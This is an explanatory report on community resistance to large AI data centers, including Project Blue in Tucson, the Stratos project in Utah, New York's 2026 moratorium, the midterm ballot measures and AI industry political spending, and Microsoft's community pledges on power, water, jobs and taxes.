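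On a very hot day, a chiller of this kind uses about one unit of electricity for every three or four units of heat it removes. A hall with 100 megawatts of computers might need another 25 to 33 megawatts for cooling, several times what evaporative equipment would use. The yearly average is much lower, because the fans alone may be enough on cool nights. Some of the newest AI chips can also run on coolant at about 45°C, and a data center full of them might rarely need chillers.

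Beale's original design probably also used outside air for much of the year. Evaporating 870 acre-feet of water a year removes about 80 megawatts of heat on average, a small part of what a 600-megawatt campus gives off. The campus would have used the water in hot weather, when Tucson's gardens, parks and farms also need it most.

Power stations also use water. Most boil it to make steam that drives a turbine, and many evaporate more water to condense the steam. A 2012 review by Jordan Macknick and colleagues at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory found that a modern gas plant with cooling towers typically consumes about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour and a coal plant nearly 700, while solar panels need very little. Gas plants of that type supplying a steady 600 megawatts would consume about 3,200 acre-feet a year, almost four times what Beale had wanted for cooling the same campus.

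An air-cooled data center can therefore move some of its water use to a power station. Suppose the redesign raised Project Blue's average demand by 60 megawatts. Supplying that from the same gas plants would consume about 320 acre-feet of water a year, while the campus would save about 770. The redesign would still save about 450 acre-feet a year overall, though the power station might draw on a different aquifer. Solar power would avoid nearly all of the power station's water use. Beale has pledged to match the campus's electricity use with new renewable energy, but the county administrator said they had not agreed on the cost, the timing or who would verify it, according to AZBEX, a construction news service.

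### What happened after Tucson refused

Amazon Web Services withdrew from Project Blue after the project switched from water to air cooling, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). A Beale executive told state regulators that the company was confident it would have a customer by the time the data center opened. Meanwhile, the county was close to completing the sale without the annexation.

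The project still needed electricity, and on December 3, 2025, the Arizona Corporation Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, approved a special supply agreement between Tucson Electric Power and the developers. Nearly two dozen members of the public had urged it to vote no (Arizona Capitol Times, 2025), but four of the five commissioners voted yes. Vice Chairman Nick Myers defended the decision, saying it was essential that "growth pays for growth" (Arizona Corporation Commission, 2025). Outsiders could not easily check whether the agreement would achieve this, because the utility and the developers had negotiated the rates in private. The state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, contested the approval for that reason and warned of large price increases (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Kris Mayes Contests Utility Regulators Hasty Approval*).

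Construction is under way. Kunichoff (2026), in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*, reports that crews have cleared the desert brush and drilled wells, and that Beale says the first phase could be complete by the end of 2028. The company that owns the wells has state permits to pump 96 acre-feet a year. Local hostility has continued. In July, a Tucson recycling business stopped supplying water to the construction crews after a public backlash, Cree (2026) reported in *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*.

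The council's refusal did not stop the data center, but it probably cut the project's on-site water use by almost 90%. However, the 96 acre-feet will be groundwater instead of treated wastewater, and Tucson won't get the pipes Beale had offered to pay for.

Pima County also changed its rules in September 2025 so that new nondisclosure agreements expire. Older agreements stayed secret, reportedly because the county's lawyers thought it could not amend contracts it had already signed. One of these agreements concealed a data center proposed near the town of Sahuarita until *Another secret data center* (Ferguson, 2026) revealed it a year later.

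### How a state authority approved Stratos

Kevin O'Leary, an investor known from the television show *Shark Tank*, is the main backer of the Stratos Project, the 9-gigawatt plan for 40,000 acres in Utah. He is developing it through his company, O'Leary Digital. The site is dry grazing land north of the Great Salt Lake, in a county of about 65,000 people.

A developer would ordinarily take such a plan to the county, but O'Leary's went to the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), which the Utah legislature created in 2007 to support development around military bases. MIDA can designate a "project area" and, within it, set land-use rules, levy taxes and issue bonds much as a city can. To include private land, it needs the consent of the owners and the county. The military connection is that the data center could serve defense computing, and the governor's office says the Air Force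 had asked MIDA to find places for independent power and computing.

The governor appoints five of the seven voting members of MIDA's board, and leaders of the legislature appoint the other two, according to *5 things to know about MIDA* (Knox and Cabrera, 2026). The state's economic development office referred the project to MIDA in January 2026, about three months before the county commissioners discussed it in public. When residents objected in May, Governor Spencer Cox said he had no control over MIDA, and county commissioner Lee Perry said the county had turned the project over to it, according to UPR's *How Utah policy changes cleared a path for Stratos data center project* (2026). Their answers left residents with no elected official who accepted responsibility for the decision.

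The main votes took place on the morning of April 24. Draft minutes published by MIDA (2026) show that in about an hour the board unanimously adopted the plan for the area, its land-use rules, an energy tax, and agreements with the developer and the county. O'Leary and military representatives spoke in favor, and the minutes record no public comments. The developer's agreement gives it "vested rights" in the new land-use rules, which generally means that officials can't tighten them for this project later.

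The board set the data center's energy tax at 0.5%, well below the 6% maximum, to keep Utah competitive with other states. MIDA still expects Box Elder County to receive at least $30 million a year during the first phase and about $108 million a year once everything is complete. If the developer builds that much, the county would receive more than $1,600 a year per resident, a large sum for a rural county. Opponents say the agreement also returns 80% of the property tax on the campus and all of the tax on its equipment. If they are right, Box Elder would give up most of the revenue that makes data centers profitable for Loudoun County.

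The county commissioners approved the project on May 4, with limits on noise, building height and light. A guest on WNYC's *The small Utah county fighting a massive data center* put the crowd at about 1,100. People shouted, and the commissioners left the room and finished the meeting by video, according to Oil & Gas Watch, an environmental news service.

The commissioners' reason was that much of the county had no zoning. Perry later explained in KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* that this left them little ability to block the plans. They hoped an agreement would at least give them "a seat at the table", a phrase quoted in Utah Citizens' Counsel's *Power, Water, and Preemption*. Their concern was reasonable, since a developer might have built on unzoned land without accepting any of their conditions. But they seem to have had more leverage than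 they used. The project area needed their consent to take effect, and without it O'Leary would have lost MIDA's tax terms. They could also have asked for more time.

Some residents tried to put the decision to a referendum. The county attorney denied their request, and the residents went to court. The case was still pending in October.

### What O'Leary has and has not got

O'Leary's company has so far raised little of the money its plan would require. Its October 2026 water application described 11 clusters of buildings and 7.5 gigawatts of power generation. The company had raised $20 million and was looking for another $30 million, according to Banta (2026), in *Kevin O’Leary again claims his data center project will send more water*. It also had agreements to buy about 11,000 acres. Gas plants with that much capacity would cost well over $10 billion, excluding computers, so $20 million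 is enough to pay engineers and lawyers but not to build a data center. In the summer, The New Republic's *This Data Center Is Everything That Everyone Hates About AI* noted that Stratos did not yet have a tenant.

The planned size of the project is also unclear. In June, O'Leary agreed to halve the area to 20,000 acres after Stuart Adams, the president of the state senate and chair of MIDA's board, publicly demanded a 75% cut. Cabrera (2026) reports in *O’Leary agrees to cut Stratos data center area in half* that nobody had yet applied for a construction permit. The Next Web's *Kevin O’Leary admits he ‘screwed up’ his giant Utah data centre plan* quoted O'Leary as saying he had "really screwed this up" and reported that he would shrink the project to one gigawatt. The October application doesn't support the one-gigawatt figure. O'Leary Digital's chief executive, Paul Palandjian, has said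 that the first phase will be limited to 1.5 gigawatts of generation, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*, but those involved still talk of eventually generating up to 9 gigawatts.

Project Blue is therefore much closer to being built than the Hansel Valley project, although it is less than a tenth of the size. It has a site and an approved electricity supply, but no publicly named customer.

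### The comparison with farming

Stratos needs water to go ahead as planned, so O'Leary Digital wants to take over a ranch's right to divert up to 1,712 acre-feet a year from a spring-fed stream for irrigation. Its engineers expect the finished project to divert 1,215 acre-feet, return 229 to the stream and consume 987. Consumption matters more than diversion because other people and wildlife can use the water that returns. The company argues that the ranch consumes more than the project would, so the change would leave more water for the Great Salt Lake, which has been shrinking for decades. It would also build a 2.5-mile pipeline to carry unused water toward the lake.

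In KSL's *Environmental groups file challenge to Stratos data center water-use application*, Palandjian compares the 987 acre-feet to what a golf course in southern Utah uses. Defenders of data centers often make a similar comparison with farming, which is fair but limited. Farms account for roughly three-quarters of the water people use in both Utah and Arizona, and much of it grows feed for cattle. In 2023 the ecologist Ben Abbott and colleagues estimated that the Great Salt Lake needed about another million acre-feet a year to recover. Stratos would consume about a thousandth of that. To save the lake, Utah will mainly have to change how it farms, and replacing a hay field with a business that uses less water is one way to start.

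The argument fails if the new business doesn't use less water than the farm did. Utah's wildlife agency has formally protested the application because it appears to enlarge the ranch's water right and could harm wildlife and the agency's water rights nearby. Earthjustice, representing five environmental groups, objects that a seasonal farm supply would become a year-round industrial one. State engineer Teresa Wilhelmsen, who decides on water rights, will have to work out how much water the ranch has actually consumed.

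A thousand acre-feet is very little water for Utah as a whole, but it may be a large part of one desert stream's flow, and water that a farmer saves in another valley doesn't reach the wetlands downstream. A farmer can also leave a field unplanted in a very dry year, at a cost, while a data center needs cooling every day. In Tucson, the comparison with alfalfa shows only that Beale's request was modest. Nobody was farming the site, so the data center wouldn't replace any irrigation.

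Abbott, who runs the conservation group Grow the Flow, doubts that O'Leary can generate so much power with so little water. In KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center*, he says that no combined-cycle gas plant, which adds a steam turbine to a gas turbine, comes close to the proposed ratio of water to power. At full output, the project would consume about 5 gallons of water per megawatt-hour, one-fortieth of what a typical plant with cooling towers uses. But Macknick and colleagues found that combined-cycle plants with dry cooling use only about 2 gallons per megawatt-hour, so Abbott's claim is too strong. Dry-cooled plants do cost more and produce less power on hot days.

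He is right, though, that the company has not explained how it would do this. Its application calls the power plants combined-cycle in one place and piston engines in another, and Banta reports that the company has not settled on a technology. Public accounts of the amount of water also differ widely. The Utah Governor's Office's *FAQ on Stratos Project* compared the campus's continuing demand to that of a large office complex. By October, Palandjian was promising to consume less than 900,000 gallons a day, including water for the power plants.

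### What secrecy and speed gained and cost

Secrecy helped Beale get its rezoning and a contract for the land before most residents knew enough to object. Without these, the city's refusal might have ended the project. But Beale then lost the city's water and its customer, and had to redesign the cooling. The trade directory had expected the first buildings to open as early as 2027, so the delay is probably a year or more. Secrecy was not the only reason for this, since many people in Tucson would have opposed any large new user of water. But if Beale had been more open, it might have found out much earlier that air cooling was the only acceptable design, and either persuaded Amazon to accept it or looked for another customer.

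O'Leary gained favorable taxes and vested rights within ten days, and he still has both. Since then, moving so fast has mainly caused delay. He withdrew his first application for water after nearly 4,000 people protested it, and he withdrew a second one too. Withdrawing the first canceled the protests against it, so opponents had to file again, at $15 each. More than 900 protests had arrived by the December 1 deadline, and a decision may take up to 18 months, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (2026). Anyone who dislikes the decision can then go to court.

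Publishing so little at the start also left the public to judge the project by other people's numbers. In May, Robert Davies, a professor at Utah State University, calculated that its heat could raise nearby nighttime temperatures by 28°F. O'Leary's side and Governor Cox rejected estimates like this as inaccurate, but Abbott asked why the developers had not released their own, as Utah News Dispatch's *Critics call for more details about Stratos data center* reports. Davies may well be wrong, since a figure for the whole valley depends heavily on wind and how far the heat spreads, but residents had no other figure to compare with his. O'Leary also claimed, without evidence, that Chinese money was funding the opposition, and is now being sued for defamation.

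So far, the project has hurt the politicians who helped O'Leary more than it has hurt him. Adams lost his primary on June 23 to a rival who criticized his support for the project, and Perry and another commissioner, Boyd Bingham, lost theirs the same month. On May 29, Cox signed an executive order, *Establishing a Higher Bar for Data Center Development in Utah* (Cox, 2026), telling state agencies to ensure that data centers don't increase water consumption and that the public has a meaningful chance to comment. Agencies must also coordinate with MIDA, but the order doesn't bind MIDA.

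Neither data center is running, so it is too early to say whether either place will become a sacrifice zone. Judged only by how much say residents had, Hansel Valley comes closer. People in Tucson had public meetings, figures for water use and a council that could refuse the developers something important, even though the county let the project continue. In Box Elder County, which includes Hansel Valley, the state had set the terms before the only large public meeting. The landowners consented, but they are the ones who will be paid for the land.

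Other developers may now find it harder to build in either place. On December 2, Box Elder County banned data centers on its unincorporated land if they need 10 megawatts or more, and it zoned the areas that had no zoning. The ban doesn't apply to Stratos, the data center residents were protesting.

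## New York's moratorium and the 2026 midterm elections

Box Elder County's ban came at the end of a year in which opponents of data centers went beyond fighting individual projects. In July, New York became the first state to suspend approvals for large data centers, and in November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about them. How much this has hurt the industry depends on whether companies built less as a result or only built elsewhere.

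### New York's pause

Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the moratorium on July 14, 2026, through Executive Order No. 62. It lasts a year and covers data centers that "consume or can consume" 50 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Linklaters. Fifty megawatts would supply about 40,000 average homes. Quartz (2026) reports that smaller data centers, such as those serving hospitals and universities, can go ahead.

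The order directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to withhold discretionary permits, which an agency can refuse or attach conditions to after weighing a project's effects. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, the department must pause its review of incomplete applications to build or expand a data center. The order doesn't ban construction outright, so a project that needs no further discretionary permits can continue.

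During the pause, the Department of Public Service, which oversees the state's utilities, must study how large data centers would affect New York. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) says the order gave the department 60 days to open a proceeding. The department must then take public comments and prepare a generic environmental impact statement, which examines a whole type of project so that the state can use the findings to judge individual applications. Hochul was responding to concerns about energy, water, air quality and noise, according to ECOS, an association of state environmental agencies. Virginia's legislature commissioned a similar study only after the state had hundreds of data centers.

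The New York legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on June 4. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

| | Hochul's order | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest data center covered | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
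| Length | One year | One year |
| Who leads the environmental study | Department of Public Service | Department of Environmental Conservation |
| Electricity rates | The state studies how to divide costs | Utilities must put large data centers in their own class |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Passed but not signed |

Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) describes the bill's threshold and study, and the campaign group NY Renews lists its separate class for electricity rates and its renewable energy goals. In July, the Rockland County Business Journal expected Hochul to veto the bill because her order had superseded it. She had not vetoed it when she won re-election in November. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that supporters rallied on December 2 for her to sign it. If she signs,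 New York will also pause data centers of 20 to 50 megawatts, and the pause could outlast her order, which expires in July 2027.

Estimates of how much development the order affects vary widely. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the figure at $10 billion. But Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reports that, when asked about a single $19.4 billion data center in Genesee County, a member of Hochul's staff said the order would affect any project that still needed discretionary permits. The amount at stake looks larger still when measured in power. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12,000 megawatts of data centers to New York's grid, and more than 8,000 of those megawatts had joined the queue in 2025. A request to connect costs far less than a building,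 though, and developers often make several before choosing a site.

New York also had little to lose from a pause, since it has almost no large data centers (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*). But critics warned that the pause could send billions of dollars of investment to competing states and deprive New Yorkers of construction jobs and tax revenue, according to Fox Business' *New York becomes first state to freeze new AI data centers*. If they are right, the moratorium will hurt New York but only inconvenience the industry.

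Other states have done less. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium before New York's did, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a data center already under contract, Good Good Good's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul establishes the nation's first statewide moratorium* reports. In June, Arizona began a three-year pause on new sales tax breaks for data centers, which makes building there more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

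### The national bill

A national moratorium would stop companies from moving to another state. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York have introduced a bill for one, to allow time for more research and public input. In The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*, Sanders says opponents of data centers come from every political persuasion. He says they ask whether their children will have jobs, whether they will have any privacy, and why they should help companies owned by the richest people in the world.

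Those questions are much broader than New York's. A state can study noise, water and electricity rates in a year and then write rules for them. No environmental study will settle whether AI leaves people's children without work, so a moratorium that lasts until that is settled could go on for a very long time. Sanders's reasons match what Bapna describes as the second tier of the backlash, distrust of what the data centers are for.

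The industry usually objects that a state moratorium will send investment to neighboring states, but under a national moratorium the concern is that investment will go abroad. Altman's argument that the United States must build before authoritarian governments do therefore applies more directly to this bill than to a county board's decisions. The bill also has little chance of becoming law while Donald Trump can veto it, since he has said that communities refusing data centers will end up poor.

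Paris Marx, who is also critical of data centers, faulted Sanders's AI bill in Democracy Now!'s *Hyperscale* (2026), an October interview about Marx's book on the buildout. Marx also said that the idea of AI deciding within ten years to wipe out humanity was "a mix of science fiction and delusion", and an effective distraction from the harm AI products already do. That is a good reason not to base a moratorium on fear of extinction, but not a reason to oppose one meant to protect electricity bills or water supplies.

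### What voters decided directly

In early April 2026, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five local measures for the whole year. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that voters had decided 47 measures by November 13 and had limited data centers in 46 of them. Four more votes were due in December in Arkansas, Maine and North Dakota.

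The first was in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a small city where Vantage is building a campus that Trump supports. On April 7 its voters approved a measure, by 2,710 to 1,371, that requires a public vote before the city creates a large tax incremental district. Such a district uses a development's future property taxes to pay for roads, pipes and other costs of building it. *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes the measure as a restriction on future data centers, and it doesn't affect the Vantage project. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, went further and banned data centers throughout the city, with 88% in favor. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports that only another election can lift the ban.

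On November 3, the data center industry lost 40 of 41 ballot contests. It won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for some kinds of development, including data centers. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 27 measures that passed and either limited data centers or expressed opposition to them. Five were full bans and twelve were partial bans, and 11 of those 17 were in Ohio. In the other 13 losses, people limited data centers by voting no, for instance by refusing to uphold a rezoning.

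Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that a group called Conserve Ohio backed restrictions in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. Several, including those in Sunbury, Pataskala and Urbana, won more than 70% of the vote, which would be hard without support from many Republicans.

Votes take place mainly where opposition is already organized, because opponents usually have to collect signatures to get a measure onto the ballot. These places are therefore not a random sample of the country. Some attempts elsewhere failed. Organizers in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed, and a judge ruled that residents of Independence, in the same state, could not vote on a data center's tax incentives. In Ohio, a proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts needed 413,487 signatures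 and did not reach the November ballot.

The local measures also have a narrower legal effect than the results suggest. A city's ban applies only within city limits, and developers mostly want large, cheap sites outside them. Some measures don't decide whether a data center gets built. Clarksville, Arkansas, for example, scheduled two questions for December 1 on up to $55 billion of bonds for one project, and a no vote would only make the financing harder.

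Elections for local office may matter more, because they change how officials behave in places that never hold a referendum. In April, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed every city council member who was up for election, largely because the council had approved a $6 billion data center. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) notes that the surrounding county votes heavily Republican. It also reports that someone fired more than a dozen bullets at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis council member who supported a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Part-time officials deciding on a rezoning now have to consider re-election and their own safety as well as tax revenue.

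### Candidates and exit polls

Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Greg Abbott after calling on him to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won the Senate race there, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. A research group expects the exemption to cost $3.3 billion. Governors-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms of Georgia and Hannah Pingree of Maine want to pause construction, so Maine may soon have the moratorium that Mills vetoed.

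Democrats also took control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's electric utilities, for the first time since 1996. This is probably the result most directly related to data centers among the races for office, because data centers' effect on electricity bills was a central issue when the party won two seats on the commission in 2025, and the commission can act on it.

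The other victories are harder to interpret because Democrats did well almost everywhere. They won Senate seats in Iowa and Kansas and will control most state legislative chambers for the first time since 2010. A candidate who attacked data centers in Texas might have won by campaigning on another issue. Ruddock, who is pleased with the results, warns that one issue seldom decides a statewide race and lists grocery prices, corruption and immigration enforcement among voters' other concerns. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, presented data centers as part of the rising cost of living.

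Commentators were less careful. Mansoor (2026) concludes in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* that people hate data centers, and Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, calls the election "a crushing blow" to Silicon Valley's dreams of dominance. Exit polls partly support them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed building data centers in their communities. Britschgi, who had earlier written that voters weren't very agitated about data centers, reported in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) that a majority told exit pollsters it was a top issue.

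However, a voter can have several top issues and can oppose a data center without choosing a senator for that reason. The best evidence linking the issue to the parties is an exit poll commissioned by Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group with a stake in the issue. The poll found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026).

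Data centers were also only one of several complaints about AI. Jarvis (2026), in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, approvingly quotes a Politico article that credited the result to "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates". Parents' worries about what chatbots tell their children don't depend on where the data centers are. The ballot measures are better evidence of voters' views on data centers than any Senate race because they concerned only development. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, cites electricity costs, local control, and the speed of the buildout as reasons for those votes.

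### What AI money bought

AI companies and investors tried to influence the election through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the money came from two networks with opposing goals. Leading the Future, whose donors include investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

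The most expensive fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped write a state AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in a Democratic primary for Congress, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network could claim that voters had endorsed its views.

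Data centers were more clearly an issue in South Carolina. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline". After Graham lost, Public First described the election as a crushing blow to the AI industry's efforts against regulation. The group has an interest in that interpretation and is funded largely by an AI company.

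Reports of the industry's losses can also mix AI with cryptocurrency. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the two industries' committees had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election and had spent $74.7 million on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on Ohio's Senate race. Less than $11 million went to the other losing campaigns, and some of that was crypto money too. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, reported that crypto committees spent over $170 million in total.

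AI committees lost relatively little in competitive races because they mostly stayed out of them. An analysis by The Intercept found that, as of late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) presents this as a change of tactics by a lobby that had learned how unpopular AI was. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

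The sums are small for this industry. At Cleanview's estimate of revenue per megawatt, a data center the size of Colossus 2 could earn the whole $79 million in about three days. The failure to persuade enough people may matter more. Build American AI, a Leading the Future affiliate with $50 million to defend data centers, campaigned heavily in Ohio. Its advertisements may have changed some minds, but nowhere near enough to keep many towns there from restricting data centers afterward.

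### Counting blocked projects

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, publishes the most widely quoted measure of how opposition has affected data center projects. It counted at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. A project counts as delayed if opposition has held it up without ending it, whether through a lawsuit, a postponed vote or a moratorium.

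In its first report, which covered May 2024 to March 2025, Data Center Watch found that opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. If the proportions were the same in early 2026, about $37 billion of the $130 billion was blocked. By dollar value, opponents were blocking or delaying projects at roughly seven times the earlier rate, partly because opposition had grown and partly because companies were proposing much larger data centers.

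A blocked project may still be built. Project Blue, for example, went ahead after Tucson refused to annex it. Developers may also pursue several sites for one data center, expecting to use only the best. If two counties refuse and a third accepts, a tracker could record two blocked projects even though the company built the one data center it planned.

The count can also be too low. Companies keep many proposals secret, so some fail before anyone outside the local government knows about them. Other projects are never proposed because developers avoid counties where residents are angry. The Digital Gateway can be counted because it had a plan, but there is no way to count the projects that companies now decide not to propose in Prince William County.

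### How fast companies are still building

If opposition were seriously holding the industry back, companies should eventually buy fewer chips, since chips are useless without a building and power. They had not done so by mid-2026. Epoch AI (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, but the slowdown came before most of the local opposition, so the opposition can't have caused it.

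Electricity use is growing more slowly because newer chips do more computing with each unit of power. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that the world's data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, about twice their 2025 use. The increase equals the consumption of nearly 60 gigawatts of additional data centers running continuously. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports the agency's spending projection. The $130 billion of projects Data Center Watch counted in one quarter equals about 3% of that $4 trillion, and most of those projects may still go ahead.

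The agency does expect limits on growth. It lists delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (the manufacturing step that joins processors and memory into a working unit), but not local opposition. It also says that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, and that companies will not build all of them.

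The first item may include some opposition, because people also object to substations and power lines. Loudoun County's pause covers substations, for example, so anyone recording why a Virginia project opened late might reasonably blame the grid.

The shortages also make opposition look less disruptive. A developer who has to wait two years for a grid connection loses no time if the county takes one of those years to approve the rezoning. But if utilities and manufacturers catch up, the same year of hearings will delay the data center. The bans of November 2026 will matter most then, since few of the projects they prevent could have opened before 2028.

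## Microsoft's promises and other offers to host communities

Companies can try to avoid more bans by offering their neighbors better terms, and Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), published on January 13, is the most detailed offer so far. Three months earlier, Microsoft had dropped a planned data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. The company now makes five promises to communities where it builds, owns and operates data centers, covering electricity, water, jobs, taxes and training. The promises don't appear to cover data centers where Microsoft rents space from other companies. None of them addresses noise, which is often the main complaint of the people who live closest.

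No outside body checks the plan as a whole. On the day Microsoft released the plan, Stand.earth (2026) called it a sales pitch that asks communities to "just trust us". That criticism is fair for some of the promises, but residents can already check others.

### The five promises

Microsoft says it will ask utilities and state commissions to charge it enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centers, including new grid equipment. The company can't set its own rates, so this promise becomes binding only where a commission approves such a rate. In Wisconsin, Microsoft supported a proposed rate that would charge "Very Large Customers" what it costs to serve them. Commissions are also the only outsiders able to check whether Microsoft is covering the full cost, because they can examine a utility's accounts.

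Even a data center that pays all its own costs can raise the price of power for everyone else in a regional market, as happened in PJM's auctions. Microsoft's response is to add supply, and it says it has contracted for 7.9 gigawatts of new generation on the grid that serves much of the Midwest, more than double its consumption. How much this helps depends on the kind of plant, since a gigawatt of solar panels produces about a quarter as much electricity in a year as a gigawatt plant that runs constantly.

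Microsoft promises to put back more water than it takes. It also aims to cut the water its data centers use per unit of electricity by 40% from the 2022 level by 2030, and had achieved a 25% cut by 2025, according to ESG Today's *Microsoft Hits Water Positive Target 5 Years Ahead of 2030 Goal*. Total use can still grow, since a company that cut this ratio by 40% while doubling its electricity use would need 20% more water. The Star's *Microsoft pledged to save water* (2026), a New York Times story from late January, reported that Microsoft expected its data centers to use more than twice as much water in 2030 as in 2020, including in places with shortages.

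Microsoft replaces water by paying for projects such as repairing leaks in city pipes and restoring wetlands that let water sink into the ground. In *Responsibly building the AI future*, published in July 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief sustainability officer, Melanie Nakagawa, reported that the company had for the first time replenished more water worldwide than it withdrew, in the year to June 2025, before the plan existed. They also accepted that global volumes are "not enough", since restoring a wetland in one state does not refill an aquifer in another.

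The January plan sets a stricter standard, under which Microsoft would return more water to a water district than it withdraws from it. On a web page about water, the company offers to replenish more than it *consumes* locally. If a data center withdrew 100 million gallons, evaporated 70 million and sent 30 million to the sewer, Microsoft would have to put back more than 100 million gallons under the January wording, but only more than 70 million under the web page's wording.

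Microsoft has kept its promise to publish more about each site. In July it released the power and water use of every campus. *Microsoft Shares Data Center Campus Power and Water Usage*, by the journalist Rich Miller (2026), called this a meaningful step. Some of the figures are estimates because most of Microsoft's sites don't meter the water they discharge, according to the environmental fact sheet accompanying its annual report (Microsoft, 2026). The accounting firm Deloitte reviewed specified information in the fact sheet's first section, as Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) explains, but the campus figures are in the second.

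The firmest part of Microsoft's water promise is what the company has already built or paid for, because that will remain even if its policy changes. In Quincy, a farming town in a dry part of Washington state, Microsoft and the city built a plant that treats cooling water for data centers to reuse. Microsoft is also spending more than $25 million on water and sewer improvements near its data center in Leesburg, Virginia.

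Microsoft promises job training but sets no target for local hiring. It signed an agreement on apprenticeships with North America's Building Trades Unions, and it will expand courses like those it runs with a community college near its campus in Boydton, Virginia. More than 550 people work at its campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where it finished the first data center in the summer of 2026. That figure comes from *Microsoft Foregoes Data Center Incentive*, a village press release published by Urban Milwaukee. The release doesn't give the number of workers who lived nearby before they were hired, so it doesn't show whether Microsoft is creating jobs "for your residents", as it promised.

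Mount Pleasant also provides the best evidence on taxes. Microsoft promised not to ask local governments for property tax reductions, but under a 2023 agreement the village owed Microsoft up to $5 million a year once the company's buildings were valuable enough. Microsoft qualified in 2026 and gave the money up. The village will get $4.9 million a year back, which it plans to use to hold down property taxes and pay for roads and fire engines without borrowing. The remaining $100,000 goes to a county development group. Microsoft was legally entitled to the whole amount, so the concession is real, though small for a company of its size. The promise does not cover state sales tax exemptions like Virginia's.

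Microsoft presents Quincy, where it has built more than twenty data centers since 2008, as its model for what a town can gain. It credits the data centers with helping to cut the town's poverty rate from 29.4% in 2013 to 13.1% in 2023. Poverty also fell nationally over that decade, but by much less. Microsoft says the county's property tax revenue has tripled in two decades to more than $180 million. Quincy has a new medical center and a renovated high school. A town starting today might not do as well, since Quincy had cheap hydroelectric power and could grow along with the industry.

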